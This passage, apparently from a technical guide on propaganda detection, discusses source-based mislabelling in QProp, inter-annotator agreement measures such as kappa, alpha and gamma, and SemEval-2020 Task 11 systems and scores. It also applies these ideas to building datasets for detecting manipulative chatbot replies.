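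Another team might have found a different share, because all three annotators belonged to the same research group and reached the higher agreement after discussion. But an error rate near this size changes what the earlier scores mean. A classifier that correctly leaves a propaganda outlet's weather report unflagged is marked wrong on QProp, even in the test on unseen outlets. The 0.64 measures agreement with MBFC's opinion of the outlet, and the classifier could be better or worse at finding propaganda than that score suggests.

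Relabelling didn't remove every shortcut, either. Jose and colleagues added 363 articles from the hand-annotated 2019 corpus, 350 of which were propaganda, while most of the relabelled QProp articles were not. Someone who knew only which corpus an article came from could have guessed its label correctly 82% of the time. This shortcut may have contributed to their detector's F1 of 0.98, although the detector also agreed closely with people on machine-written articles from outside both corpora.

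### The same shortcut with assistants

A developer who wants training data for detecting manipulation by chatbots might label replies by their source in the same way. Suppose one assistant has a hidden instruction to stop customers cancelling and another has an ordinary instruction to help. The developer collects 10,000 replies from each and labels the first set manipulative and the second harmless. The first set will include harmless replies such as "Your next payment is due on 3 May", which will be mislabelled just as a propaganda site's weather report would be.

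If the two assistants run on different models, a classifier can separate them by sentence length, common openings or use of bullet points. If they run on the same model, the classifier can still learn the wording that the hidden instruction encourages, such as the name of a discount offered to people who want to leave. It would then flag an honest reply to a customer who asked about that discount. Randomly splitting the replies into training and test sets would hide both faults, because the test replies would come from the same two assistants.

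For chatbots, the equivalent of holding out an outlet is to keep every reply from certain models and certain system prompts out of training. The developer should test new models and new prompts separately, since a detector may work on a familiar model with a new prompt but fail on a new model. The developer should also hold out whole businesses, so that the detector can't rely on product names. The QProp experiment suggests using several models, prompts and businesses, because results from a single training outlet varied so much.

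Before any of this, the developer can have every model write replies under both kinds of instruction, so that a model's style no longer predicts the label. A classifier that sees only the length of a reply, or only the customer's message, should then do no better than chance, as in the check by Jiang and colleagues.

People still need to read a sample of the replies, because the hidden instruction doesn't show whether a particular reply manipulates the customer. Models don't always follow instructions. When Jose and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 for propaganda, their detector classified only 77% of the resulting articles as propaganda. The hidden instruction is a correct label for a different task, which is detecting whether an operator gave one.

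## Marking techniques in text and measuring agreement

If labels can't come from an article's source, people have to read the text and mark each technique they find. Even professionals working from the same definitions disagree a great deal. A developer needs to know how much they disagree, and why, before training a detector on their labels or trusting its score.

### The steps of an annotation campaign

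An annotation project starts with written guidelines that define each technique, give examples and explain how to handle doubtful cases. For the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, a 2019 collection of news articles, Da San Martino and colleagues added a flowchart of questions to help annotators choose a technique. It first separated faulty reasoning from emotional appeals. The researchers hired a professional annotation company because casual online workers would take too long to learn 18 techniques.

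Annotators then train by labelling the same few texts and comparing results, and the researchers rewrite the definitions that caused trouble. *HQP* (2023), which presents a corpus of tweets about the war in Ukraine, describes three such rewrites. The researchers stopped the first time agreement passed 0.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect, which makes that figure optimistic. The workers who then labelled the tweets as propaganda or not reached 0.71 on a similar scale, even though the researchers discarded and repeated any batch in which two workers agreed poorly.

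Two annotators then label each text without seeing each other's work, because agreement reached after discussion would show little about whether the guidelines are clear. A consolidator goes through the results with them and settles the final labels. A large annotation project also needs a check across the whole corpus, since different pairs may settle the same question differently. For example, if annotators label the same slogan "slogans" in eight articles and "flag-waving" in four, someone has to notice the inconsistency and choose one label.

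### Kappa and alpha

Suppose two annotators look for one technique in the same 100 sentences. Each marks 10 sentences, and they have 6 of these in common.

| | B marks the sentence | B leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| A marks the sentence | 6 | 4 |
| A leaves it | 4 | 86 |

They agree on 92 sentences, so their raw agreement is 92%. But most of this is agreement that a sentence contains nothing. If each annotator had marked 10 sentences at random, both would mark a given sentence with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would leave it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They would therefore agree 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement they covered:

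kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A negative kappa means that the annotators agreed less often than they would have by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

In the example, the annotators disagree on 8% of sentences. Two labels drawn at random from all 200 would differ about 18.1% of the time, so alpha is also about 0.56. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains that alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some skipped some texts, which makes it convenient for large campaigns. It is also easy to interpret. An alpha of 0.34 means that annotators disagreed about two-thirds as often as they would by chance.

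Researchers often describe ranges of kappa or alpha with words such as "moderate" or "substantial". These conventional ranges can mislead when a text may have several labels. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that strongly negative values may be impossible with more than two annotators, so the same number doesn't mean the same thing in every annotation campaign.

F1 can also measure agreement. If B's marks serve as the gold labels and A's as predictions, precision and recall are both 6 out of 10, and F1 is 0.60. F1 doesn't count the 86 sentences that neither annotator marked. With the same marks in a text of 1,000 sentences, raw agreement would rise to 99.2% and kappa to 0.596, while F1 would stay at 0.60. Kappa gets closer to F1 as the number of unmarked items grows. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*,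 note that this arguably justifies comparing kappa with F1 in tasks where people pick phrases out of a text.

### Why spans need gamma

The sentences in the example were fixed in advance, but annotators who mark spans choose where each one starts and ends. An average article in the 2019 corpus has 5,587 characters and therefore more than 15 million possible spans. Calculating kappa requires a count of the items both annotators left unmarked, and that count would be meaningless for spans.

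F1 avoids this problem, but with exact matching, if one annotator marked "begging for bread" and another marked "will leave every family in this town begging for bread", it would count as complete disagreement, even if both had chosen appeal to fear.

Gamma, which Yann Mathet and colleagues introduced in 2015, gives partial credit. It pairs each annotator's spans with the other's and assigns a cost to every pair. The cost is higher the further apart the boundaries are, and higher again if the labels differ. A span with no partner also has a cost. Gamma uses the pairing with the lowest total cost and compares it with the cost expected by chance:

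gamma = 1 − observed cost / cost expected by chance

Da San Martino and colleagues chose gamma because it accounts for both the position and the label of each span and allows one annotator's spans to overlap. For instance, a passage that casts doubt on a politician often contains an insulting name. They calculated gamma once for spans alone and once for spans with labels. If the second value is much lower, the annotators marked the same passages but labeled them differently.

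Gamma values look low to anyone used to kappa, and the researchers describe gamma as a pessimistic measure. James notes that it has no standard scale for interpretation. A gamma of 0.3 is therefore most useful when compared with another gamma from the same annotation campaign.

### What the 2019 annotators missed

In a pilot, four annotators labelled six articles independently. Their agreement, measured by gamma, was 0.34 for spans alone and 0.31 for spans with labels. Da San Martino and colleagues considered this too low and set up two teams, each with two annotators and a consolidator. Each team covered about 220 articles.

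| Comparison | Spans only | Spans and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 with annotator 2 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Annotator 3 with annotator 4 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Annotator 1 with the final labels | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Annotator 2 with the final labels | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Annotator 3 with the final labels | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Annotator 4 with the final labels | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The higher figures in the table compare annotators with final labels they had helped to write, so they don't show that discussion raised agreement from 0.24 to 0.74. Testing whether consolidation gives repeatable results would have required both teams to consolidate the same articles separately, but they worked on different ones. For SemEval-2020, Da San Martino and colleagues enlarged the corpus to 536 articles and reported an average gamma of 0.6, again between annotators and final labels.

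Adding the labels lowered gamma only slightly, so the annotators rarely gave the same passage different labels. More often, only one of them had marked it. There were 11,122 such passages, and the teams kept 5,921 of them, or 53%. The researchers conclude that disagreement arose mainly because one annotator had missed something. But the teams rejected the other 47%, so the annotators also marked many passages they shouldn't have. They also differed in how strict they were, since the teams kept 70% of the passages that one annotator alone had marked and only 31% of another's.

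The final corpus has 7,485 instances. If the researchers counted these in the same way as the instances that only one annotator marked, then only one of two trained professionals initially noticed about four in five of the gold labels. A second annotator adds a lot of time, and the whole job took 395 hours, or about 53 minutes per article. But with only one annotator per article, the corpus would have lost many of these labels, and finding the missing passages would have lowered a detector's score.

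### Forty annotators in six languages

Stefanovitch and Piskorski (2023), in *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation*, analysed the campaign that applied the European list of 23 techniques. About 40 annotators marked 37,000 spans in news articles in six languages. Their alpha was 0.342 before curators settled the final labels. Alpha between the two curators was 0.588. This is better evidence of repeatability than the higher figures from 2019, because it compares two people with each other, while the 2019 figures compared people with their own joint decisions. The curators still disagreed about 40% as often as they would have by chance.

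Agreement also depended heavily on the technique. Disagreement was 4% for loaded language and 50% for red herring. An annotator can often recognise loaded language from a single word, but to recognise a red herring they have to decide what the argument is about and whether a new point is relevant to it. An annotation campaign should report agreement for each technique, because a single figure for the whole list doesn't show this difference.

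Better instructions could reduce some causes of disagreement among annotators, such as the reliance on technique names and outside knowledge that Piskorski and colleagues observed. Disagreement about red herrings is harder to fix, because people can understand the definition and still disagree about what is relevant.

Most pairs of annotators never labelled the same text because there were so many annotators and languages, and alpha can't directly compare someone who reads only Polish with someone who reads only Italian. Stefanovitch and Piskorski therefore proposed a measure based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It finds spans with similar meanings and checks whether different annotators gave them the same label. The measure suits the corpus-wide check described earlier, although similar sentences can deserve different labels in different articles.

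A team can also agree on habits that other teams don't share. *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (2024) describes a competition in which 51 annotators in six teams labelled news texts for propaganda. Kappa averaged about 0.21 higher within teams than across them. A developer who trains one team well will probably get consistent labels, but another well-trained team might have labelled the same texts differently.

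### Agreement and correctness

Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong if they misunderstand a definition in the same way. *Annotating the Annotators* (Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) looked for this problem in a campaign that labelled memes with 22 techniques. Two companies supplied the annotators, who worked in pairs and then met with a consolidator. Every week, an expert in argumentation checked and relabelled 100 of the consolidated memes and discussed the errors with the team.

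The researchers tested whether annotators' agreement with one another in each weekly session correlated with how closely their labels matched the expert's. The correlations were low and not statistically significant, so high agreement in a given week didn't reliably mean the labels were correct. The analysis covers only about a dozen sessions and could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but it does show that agreement can't replace checking a sample of the labels.

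Consolidation improved agreement with the expert more clearly. Individual annotators' kappa with the expert, averaged by session, ranged from 0.13 to 0.38, compared with 0.46 to 0.61 for the consolidated labels. Some of the gain could be an artefact if the expert could see the consolidated labels while checking them.

After consolidation, the expert still found 1,102 techniques that the team had missed, 706 that it had marked wrongly and 193 passages to which it had given the wrong name. Wrong marks tended to surge for a few techniques and then fall after the expert had explained them, but misses continued throughout the campaign. Bassi and colleagues suggest that wrong marks come from misunderstood definitions, which training can correct, while misses also come from overload and lapses of attention. Both explanations are plausible, but the study had no control group without an expert. It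 also treats one expert's labels as correct, although the team had validated them only through informal reviews of a sample.

Since experts are expensive, Bassi and colleagues also modelled when to call one in. They assume that discussing Z errors with an expert lowers the annotators' error rate from p to p / (1 + bZ), where b measures how fast the annotators learn. With the paper's value of b, discussing 290 errors would lower an error rate of 0.80 to about 0.71. At an error rate of 0.80, the model schedules the next check after 294 labelling decisions, or about 80 memes, and this interval shortens as the error rate falls. The estimated cost of the model's schedule was 4,716, compared with 5,469 for the fixed weekly schedule, though the researchers warn against taking this comparison literally. They also assume that discussion reduces every kind of error, but the campaign's results suggest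 that it does little for misses.

### Suggestions from a language model

A language model could reduce misses by pointing annotators to passages they might overlook. Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, tested this on tweets that earlier annotators had labelled as Russian propaganda. In the first round, three people working without help chose the most important of 14 techniques for each of 355 tweets. All three agreed on only 7.6% of the tweets, and alpha was 0.12.

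The task caused part of this disagreement. The researchers later ran a model on the tweets, and in more than 90% of the tweets where it found any propagandistic spans, it found at least two. Two annotators could therefore recognise the same techniques in a tweet and still disagree about which mattered most.

For the second round, the model marked spans and suggested a technique for each. It also chose a technique for the whole tweet, but the annotators didn't see that choice. Alpha rose to 0.59, full agreement rose to 48%, and the average time per tweet fell from 152 to 41 seconds. The annotators' majority choice matched the model's hidden choice closely, with a kappa of 0.84.

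These results don't show that the labels became more accurate. Hiding the model's overall choice did little to keep the annotators independent, because the visible suggestions usually revealed it. In tweets with at least three spans, the label of the first span matched the hidden choice 77% of the time. Three annotators who accepted the suggestions would agree with each other and with the model. The annotators also had no majority in about a tenth of the tweets, and for these the researchers filled in a model prediction before calculating kappa.

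The two rounds also used different samples of tweets, and a newcomer replaced the most experienced annotator. Sahitaj and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain some of the time saved and that people may rely too much on a model's suggestions. A better trial would randomly assign annotators to work with or without suggestions, include some deliberately wrong suggestions, and compare everyone's labels with an expert's. Such a trial is especially important for a detector of manipulation by chatbots, because the model making the suggestions may miss tactics it uses in its own replies.

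### Whether agreement limits accuracy

Researchers often treat human agreement as an upper limit on how well a system can do, since a system that learns from people's labels might seem unable to do better than they do. *Rule Writing or Annotation*, a study of people marking noun phrases, scored seven annotators against gold labels and described their F1 scores of 84 to 93 out of 100 as effectively an upper bound for systems trained on their data.

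The example with 100 sentences shows why this is wrong. The two annotators had an F1 of 0.60 with each other. Suppose they meet with a consolidator, who accepts the 6 sentences they both marked and 2 of the 4 that each marked alone, which is close to the share of such sentences kept in 2019. The gold labels then contain 10 sentences. Each annotator had marked 8 of them and 2 others, so each has an F1 of 0.80 against the gold labels. A system that marks 10 sentences and gets 9 right scores 0.90, which is higher than either annotator's score and far above their agreement with each other.

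Even without consolidation, a system can score well above the annotators' 0.60 agreement with each other. If its score is the average of its F1 against each annotator, it can reach 0.83 by marking all 14 sentences that at least one of them marked. No choice of sentences gives a higher average, because no set of marks can fully match two people who disagree.

Richie and colleagues tested the idea with simulated annotators. Two annotators labelled each item at random, according to a probability of being positive assigned to that item. A simple classifier trained on 1,000 of their labels reached an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators on new items, while the annotators reached 0.58 against each other. The classifier did better because it always chose the more likely label, whereas an annotator would sometimes leave an item unmarked even when it had a 70% chance of a positive label.

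The classifier often stayed ahead when the simulated annotators differed in strictness, but it fell behind when they relied heavily on information it didn't have. Agreement also correlated with the classifier's score (0.48), which may explain why the belief in a ceiling has lasted.

The same thing happens with real annotators. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and a language model scored 168 images on a rubric. The average kappa between two people, weighted to give partial credit for close scores, was 0.53. The model's kappa with the majority of the four was 0.73, higher than the kappa between any two people, but a majority is less erratic than one person and so easier to match. The model led by a smaller margin in a fairer comparison, which correlated both its scores and each person's with an average. Its scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the average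 of the four people, and each person's scores had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.66 with the average of the other three.

Agreement between annotators limits what a high score can mean. Suppose two teams label the same 100 sentences with equal care. Each team marks 10 as using the technique, and 8 of those are the same sentences. A system that reproduces the first team's labels perfectly scores 1.00 against that team and 0.80 against the second. If another system scores 0.90 against the first team, we can't tell from that team's labels alone whether the perfect system is better at finding the technique or has only learned the team's habits. A developer who claims that a detector outperforms people should therefore test it on labels from a team that had no part in the training data.

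### Errors and real differences

One view is that disagreement is error, which better guidelines, training and consolidation should remove. The news and meme campaigns partly support this. In 2019, the teams kept thousands of passages that one annotator had left unmarked, which suggests that many of the omissions were oversights. Meme annotators also made fewer wrong marks after the expert explained a definition.

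Some texts may have no single correct label, as Plank (2022) argues in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, although the usual effort to minimise differences between annotators assumes that every text has one. *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (2026) gives an example from tweets labelled by the writer's propagandistic intent. Kappa was only 0.31, often because several intents were plausible at once and not because the guidelines were unclear. The paper contrasts this with 0.594 for the categories of Sahitaj and colleagues. But that figure equals the alpha their annotators reached with a model's suggestions, so the suggestions may explain some of the difference.

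Readers can also disagree about a chatbot's reply for good reasons. The assistant's warning that "you would be on your own if something broke" may be useful information to someone with savings and pressure to someone who can't afford a repair. If a consolidator settles on a single label, that difference disappears from the data.

Bassi and colleagues distinguish two ways of using several annotators' perspectives. In the weak version, which they used, annotators discuss their individual judgements and then settle on one shared label. In the strong version, researchers keep the separate labels for both training and testing, so a detector could learn to predict what share of readers would object to a passage. They also released every annotator's labels, so others can try the strong version.

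Keeping every label also keeps the mistakes. In the example with 100 sentences, 8 sentences have one vote out of two, and a developer can't tell from the votes alone whether the other annotator disagreed or wasn't paying attention. The developer could find out by adding a step before the discussion, in which each annotator sees the passages only the other one marked, mixed with a few that neither marked, and answers yes or no to whether the technique is there. An annotator who now says yes probably missed the technique the first time. One who rereads the passage and still says no has made a considered judgement, and the data should record it even if the consolidator overrules it.

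## Finding and naming techniques in English news

SemEval-2020 Task 11 is a useful reference for how well trained detectors work on English news, because 44 teams took part and many described their systems. The organisers split the problem into two tasks. In span identification, a system receives an article and marks every passage that contains a technique. In technique classification, it receives a passage that annotators have already marked, with the article around it, and chooses one of 14 techniques. Of the 44 teams, 35 submitted results for the first task and 31 for the second. The best scores were about 0.52 for finding spans and 0.64 for naming techniques. A detector that had to do both would probably score lower than either.

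### The articles

Da San Martino and colleagues collected 536 articles published between mid-2017 and early 2019 from 13 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rated as propagandistic and 36 that it didn't. The ratings only determined which outlets to include. Annotators read the articles and labeled them.

| Part | Articles | Labelled passages | Passages per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 371 | 6,128 | 16.5 |
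| Development | 75 | 1,063 | 14.2 |
| Test | 90 | 1,790 | 19.9 |
| All | 536 | 8,981 | 16.8 |

Teams trained their systems on the first part, compared versions on the development set, and received the test articles only at the end. All three parts came from the same outlets, so the results don't show how well a detector would do on an unfamiliar outlet. The classifiers trained on QProp lost much of their accuracy on outlets they hadn't seen.

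The test labels also went through an extra check, in which at least three experts who hadn't worked on the original annotation discussed the articles and corrected the labels. This may be why the test articles, though slightly shorter, each have 40% more labelled passages on average than the development articles.

### Scoring a partly correct span

The span score gives partial credit for overlap. It adds up the overlaps between the system's spans and the gold spans, and averages them in two ways:

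precision = (1 / number of system spans) × sum of (shared characters / length of the system span)

recall = (1 / number of gold spans) × sum of (shared characters / length of the gold span)

One of the organisers' examples contains the words "how stupid and petty things have become in Washington". Suppose the gold span is "stupid and petty" (16 characters) and a system marks only "petty" (5 characters). Precision is 5/5 = 1.00 and recall is 5/16 = 0.31, which gives an F1 of 0.48. Each gold span has equal weight in recall, so finding a one-word insult raises recall as much as finding a three-sentence argument.

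The published formulas swap the two lengths, so precision divides by the length of the gold span and recall by the length of the system's span. This doesn't change F1 in the example, but it gives wrong results when one span overlaps several others. In the organisers' sample annotation, "stupid" and "petty" are two separate gold spans. If a system marked the whole phrase, the published formula would give an impossible precision of 2, while the formula above gives 11/16, or 0.69. The published version is therefore almost certainly a misprint, which the paper's appendix of corrections doesn't mention.

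Scoring the second task is simpler. Each passage needs one label, so micro-F1 equals accuracy. If a passage contains two techniques, the organisers list it twice, which also shows how many techniques the system should name.

### How the systems found spans

*Team DoNotDistribute at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Kranzlein, Behzad and Goharian, 2020) compares finding propaganda spans with finding the names of people and places. Names are usually short and noun-like, while a propaganda span can be anything from one word to several sentences. A system also can't rely on a list of suspicious words. When Kranzlein and colleagues gave one of their models data on how often each word had been a propaganda span by itself in the training set, its F1 was slightly lower (0.346, compared with 0.349 without the data).

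The ten best systems all used a transformer, a neural network that represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. BERT and RoBERTa, a more carefully trained version of BERT, are both transformers. Many teams had the transformer tag each word B if it begins a span, I if it continues one, and O if it is outside any span.

| Word | how | stupid | and | petty | things |
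|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | O | B | I | I | O |

Chernyavskiy, Ilvovsky and Nakov (2020), in *aschern at SemEval-2020 Task 11*, point out a weakness of this method. The transformer takes the neighbouring words into account but chooses each tag separately. It could tag "stupid" as O and "and" as I, although a span can't continue before it has begun. They therefore added a conditional random field (CRF), a final layer that chooses the tags for the whole sentence together:

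score of a tag sequence = sum of the scores for each word's tag + sum of the scores for each step from one tag to the next

An I never follows an O in the training data, so the CRF learns to give that step a very low score. The invalid sequence O-O-I-I-O then scores lower than a valid one such as O-B-I-I-O.

The CRF raised F1 on the development set from 0.478 to 0.488. Combining two models raised it to 0.496, and two simple rules for punctuation and quotation marks at the edges of spans raised it to 0.499.

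Jurkiewicz, Borchmann and colleagues (2020), in *ApplicaAI at SemEval-2020 Task 11*, also used a CRF but gained more from self-training. They trained a model on the human labels and had it label 500,000 sentences from the web. They then trained a second model on both sets of labels and repeated the process twice with new sentences. In later experiments, they trained each version ten times from different random starting points. The average F1 was 0.452 without either method, 0.474 with the CRF alone and 0.489 with one round of self-training alone. Using both gave 0.491, so the CRF added almost nothing to self-training.

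A model can learn from its own output, even though that output includes mistakes. The extra sentences expose it to far more varied wording than 371 articles can. Jurkiewicz and colleagues kept even the model's lowest-confidence labels. They used about 30 times as many machine-labelled examples as human-labelled ones, and later suspected that four times as many would have worked better.

The winning system for finding spans came from the Japanese company Hitachi. In *Hitachi at SemEval-2020 Task 11*, Morio, Morishita and colleagues (2020) combined six kinds of transformer in an ensemble, merging their outputs into one answer. They trained each kind with three different settings on five different portions of the training data, for a total of 90 models. A simple linear model then learned how much weight to give each output. They also trained the models, while teaching them to find spans, to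 name the technique at each word and to decide whether a sentence contained any technique. The system marked spans only in sentences it had classified as containing one.

On the development set, the full ensemble scored 0.494 and an ensemble of RoBERTa models alone scored 0.493, so a developer who wants to check a chatbot's replies as they appear would have little reason to run the other five kinds of model.

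### How the systems named techniques

Jurkiewicz and colleagues won the second task. They put a marker at each end of the passage and gave the model as much surrounding text as would fit. They then averaged the probabilities from three such models, two of which gave extra weight to rare techniques during training. Self-training didn't help on this task unless they combined the resulting model with others. They suggest that the machine-labelled examples contained errors from two models, one that had chosen the passages and another that had named the techniques in them.

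Chernyavskiy and colleagues' system came second, and its largest gain came from a handwritten rule. RoBERTa can process only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so it can't detect when a phrase also appears much earlier or later in an article. The rule labels a passage that annotators marked as repetition if it matches at least two other marked passages, ignoring punctuation, common words and word endings. This raised the overall score on the development set from 0.629 to 0.664. However, the rule needs a complete list of the marked passages, which a detector wouldn't have in normal use.

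Jurkiewicz and colleagues also looked for text features associated with errors. Their system misnamed about half of the passages containing "not". It also did worse when a quotation mark came before the passage or "according to" came after it, though "according to" followed only eight passages. Both are signs that a writer is reporting someone else's words. Assistants often summarise what other people have said, so a developer should test a detector separately on such summaries.

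### The results

After the competition, Da San Martino and colleagues found a bug in their scoring software. They published corrected scores and asked readers to use those. The order of the top three didn't change in either task.

| System | Spans, first published | Spans, corrected | Techniques, first published | Techniques, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitachi | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.617 | 0.631 |
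| ApplicaAI | 0.492 | 0.499 | 0.621 | 0.637 |
| aschern | 0.491 | 0.496 | 0.620 | 0.633 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.252 | 0.252 |

The small gaps in score are weak evidence of which method is better. Jurkiewicz and colleagues retrained their span system, which used a CRF and one round of self-training, several times with only the random starting point changed, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.030. That is larger than Hitachi's lead on spans and about ten times the gap between second and third place.

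The organisers also combined the teams' answers. A majority vote of the three best systems for naming techniques scored 0.636, compared with 0.621 for the best single system. Both figures come from the faulty software, and the organisers didn't recalculate the vote, so 0.636 isn't comparable with ApplicaAI's corrected 0.637. For spans, they kept only the characters that both of the top two systems had marked, which raised precision to 0.670 but lowered recall. A developer might still choose this combination for a chat window, where false warnings are especially annoying.

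Da San Martino and colleagues concluded that finding spans was easier than naming techniques, because every team beat the baseline for spans and some failed to beat the one for techniques. The organisers' comparison doesn't show which task is harder, because the two baselines are very different. The span baseline marks random stretches of text and scores almost zero. The technique baseline uses the length of the passage, which helps identify the technique because loaded language is usually short and appeals to authority are usually long. Even so, it is weak. It scored 0.265 on the development set, where a system that always answered "loaded language" would have been right for 325 of the 1,063 passages, a score of 0.306.

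### Why development scores can mislead

Before the test articles came out, teams could submit to the development set as often as they liked and see each score. This can lead to overfitting, where a system is adapted to the particular texts used to evaluate it. Suppose a team tries 50 equally good versions of a system, each with a true F1 of 0.48, and chance varies their development scores with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the 50 will typically score about 0.525. If the team submits that version, it will score about 0.48 on new articles.

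The team syrapropa fell furthest, from first place for spans on the development set, with 0.534, to 25th on the test set, with 0.362. A coding error explains about half of the drop in score, which the organisers had suggested was due to overfitting. Li and Xiao (2020), in *syrapropa at SemEval-2020 Task 11*, report that their code had miscalculated where spans ended, which raised recall on the development set to 0.808. They fixed the error and withdrew the score. Their basic model scored 0.448 on the development set with the corrected code and 0.362 on the test set, still a considerable drop.

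The team PALI is a cleaner example, since nobody has reported an error in its score. It fell from second place to 18th.

| Team | Set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALI | Development | 0.496 | 0.554 | 0.524 |
| PALI | Test | 0.532 | 0.328 | 0.406 |
| Hitachi | Development | 0.423 | 0.616 | 0.501 |
| Hitachi | Test | 0.565 | 0.474 | 0.516 |

Overfitting may not fully explain the drop here either. On the test set, PALI's precision rose slightly while its recall fell sharply. Hitachi's precision also rose and its recall fell. We would expect this pattern if the extra check had added labels that the original annotators missed. Some flags that would have counted as false on the development set would then count as right, and there would be more passages to miss. Systems that marked few passages would be hurt most. We can't separate this effect from overfitting using the published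 scores.

A detector needs a final test set separate from the one used to choose between versions. The same annotation process should produce the labels for both sets, because otherwise a change in the score may come from the annotators instead of the detector.

### Finding and naming together

A working detector has to find a passage before it can name the technique in it. SemEval-2020 didn't measure the two steps together, because every system in the naming task received passages that annotators had already marked.

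Hitachi's scores allow a rough estimate of how well its system would both find and name techniques. If it named techniques as accurately in the passages it found itself as in those the annotators had marked, about 63% of its correctly found passages would also have the correct name. Precision and recall would both be multiplied by 0.63, and F1 would fall from 0.517 to about 0.33.

The real figure could be lower, because many of the spans a system finds are incomplete. On the development set, Jurkiewicz and colleagues' system found 23% of the gold spans completely and 43% partly, and missed 33%. A model given only half of a false dilemma may not recognise it. The rule for repetition would also work less well, since it can't match a phrase to an earlier use that the span finder missed. But passages that are easy to find may also be easy to name, which would raise the figure.

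The 2019 competition scored both steps together, and its best system reached an F1 of only 0.249. Those systems were older and had to choose among 18 techniques instead of 14, so a 2020 system would probably have done better. The low scores were one reason the organisers separated the steps the following year.

The second task has no "no technique" label, because every passage in it contains a technique. A model trained on it will therefore name a technique for any passage it receives, including those the span finder marked by mistake. In a chat window, the user would see an ordinary sentence labelled "appeal to fear", and the specific name might make the mistake more convincing. A developer can reduce this risk by including passages without a technique when training the second model, so that it can reject passages marked by mistake.

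### Other scores on the same articles

Papers that use this corpus sometimes report much higher scores. Patil, Singh and Agarwal (2020), in *BPGC at SemEval-2020 Task 11*, scored their systems with both token F1, which measures whether each word is correctly marked as inside or outside a span, and span F1, the official measure.

| Model | Token F1 | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, single words | 0.428 | 0.344 |
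| BERT, with sentence and article context | 0.815 | 0.349 |
| RoBERTa, with sentence and article context | 0.814 | 0.368 |

Adding context to the BERT model nearly doubled token F1 but hardly changed span F1, probably because of how Patil and colleagues divided their data. They calculated token F1 on 5% of the words in the training articles, chosen word by word, so the model had already trained on other words from the same sentences. If it had learned that a sentence contained propaganda, it could predict the labels of the held-out words from their neighbours. They calculated span F1 on the separate development articles, where this shortcut wasn't available.

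In 2026, Jose and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.98 for a detector trained partly on articles from this corpus. Their detector only judged whole articles, so its score can't be compared with 0.517 for finding spans or 0.637 for naming techniques.

Two scores for the same task may come from different articles. The organisers kept the development leaderboard open after the competition, so later teams could keep tuning their systems to those 75 articles. A new system clearly improves on the 2020 results only if it scores higher on the 90 test articles, with the corrected software and without having used those articles to choose between versions.

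## Rare techniques and accuracy per technique

The system that won the naming task at SemEval-2020 had an overall F1 of 0.637. Its F1 was 0.78 for loaded language but only 0.08 for the label that combines bandwagon with reductio ad Hitlerum. The overall score doesn't show this gap because loaded language is much more common.

SemEval-2020 ranked teams by micro-F1, which equals accuracy in this task, so teams had little to gain from working on rare techniques. Suppose a test set has 90 passages with a common technique and 10 with a rare one, and a system correctly names the technique in 80 of the common passages and 1 of the rare ones. Its accuracy is 81%, but the average of its success rates on the two techniques (89% and 10%) is 49%. Getting 4 more passages right raises accuracy by 4 points whichever technique they contain, but it raises the average by 20 points if the technique is the rare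 one and only 2 if it is the common one.

### Scores for each technique

The table shows the winning system's corrected test scores, from Da San Martino and colleagues, beside Li and Xiao's counts of training examples. These counts are approximate, because they add up to 6,368 instead of the official 6,128. The last column gives the share of development passages that the span-finding system from the winning team, Jurkiewicz and colleagues, missed completely.

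| Technique | Training examples | F1 for naming | Missed when finding spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 2,199 | 0.78 | 29% |
| Name calling | 1,105 | 0.76 | 33% |
| Repetition | 621 | 0.59 | 40% |
| Doubt | 496 | 0.56 | 51% |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 493 | 0.37 | 39% |
| Appeal to fear | 321 | 0.47 | 25% |
| Flag-waving | 250 | 0.70 | 9% |
| Causal oversimplification | 212 | 0.23 | 44% |
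| Appeal to authority | 155 | 0.48 | 35% |
| Slogans | 138 | 0.59 | 30% |
| False dilemma | 112 | 0.51 | 45% |
| Whataboutism, straw man, red herring | 109 | 0.28 | 48% |
| Thought-terminating cliché | 80 | 0.39 | 35% |
| Bandwagon, reductio ad Hitlerum | 77 | 0.08 | 80% |

The average of the 14 naming scores, the macro-F1, is 0.49.

Da San Martino and colleagues call doubt the hardest technique to recognise and say that even 13 systems voting together scored only 0.178 on it. Their results contradict this, because the winner scored 0.56 on doubt and Hitachi scored 0.63. The 0.178 probably belongs to another technique.

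The bandwagon score also needs careful interpretation because it combines bandwagon with reductio ad Hitlerum. In the 2019 corpus, which supplied the training and development articles, Da San Martino and colleagues counted 66 cases of reductio ad Hitlerum and only 17 of bandwagon. The combined score is therefore weak evidence of how well the system recognises "everyone else is doing it" arguments.

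The score is also very noisy. The winner scored 0.80 on this label on the development set, which had only five examples of it, and 0.08 on the test set. The exact test score, 0.0833, would result from one correct flag if flags and true cases total 24, or from two if they total 48, so the winner probably flagged one or two cases correctly. The best score on this label was 0.29, from PALI, which came tenth overall.

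### Why some techniques score badly

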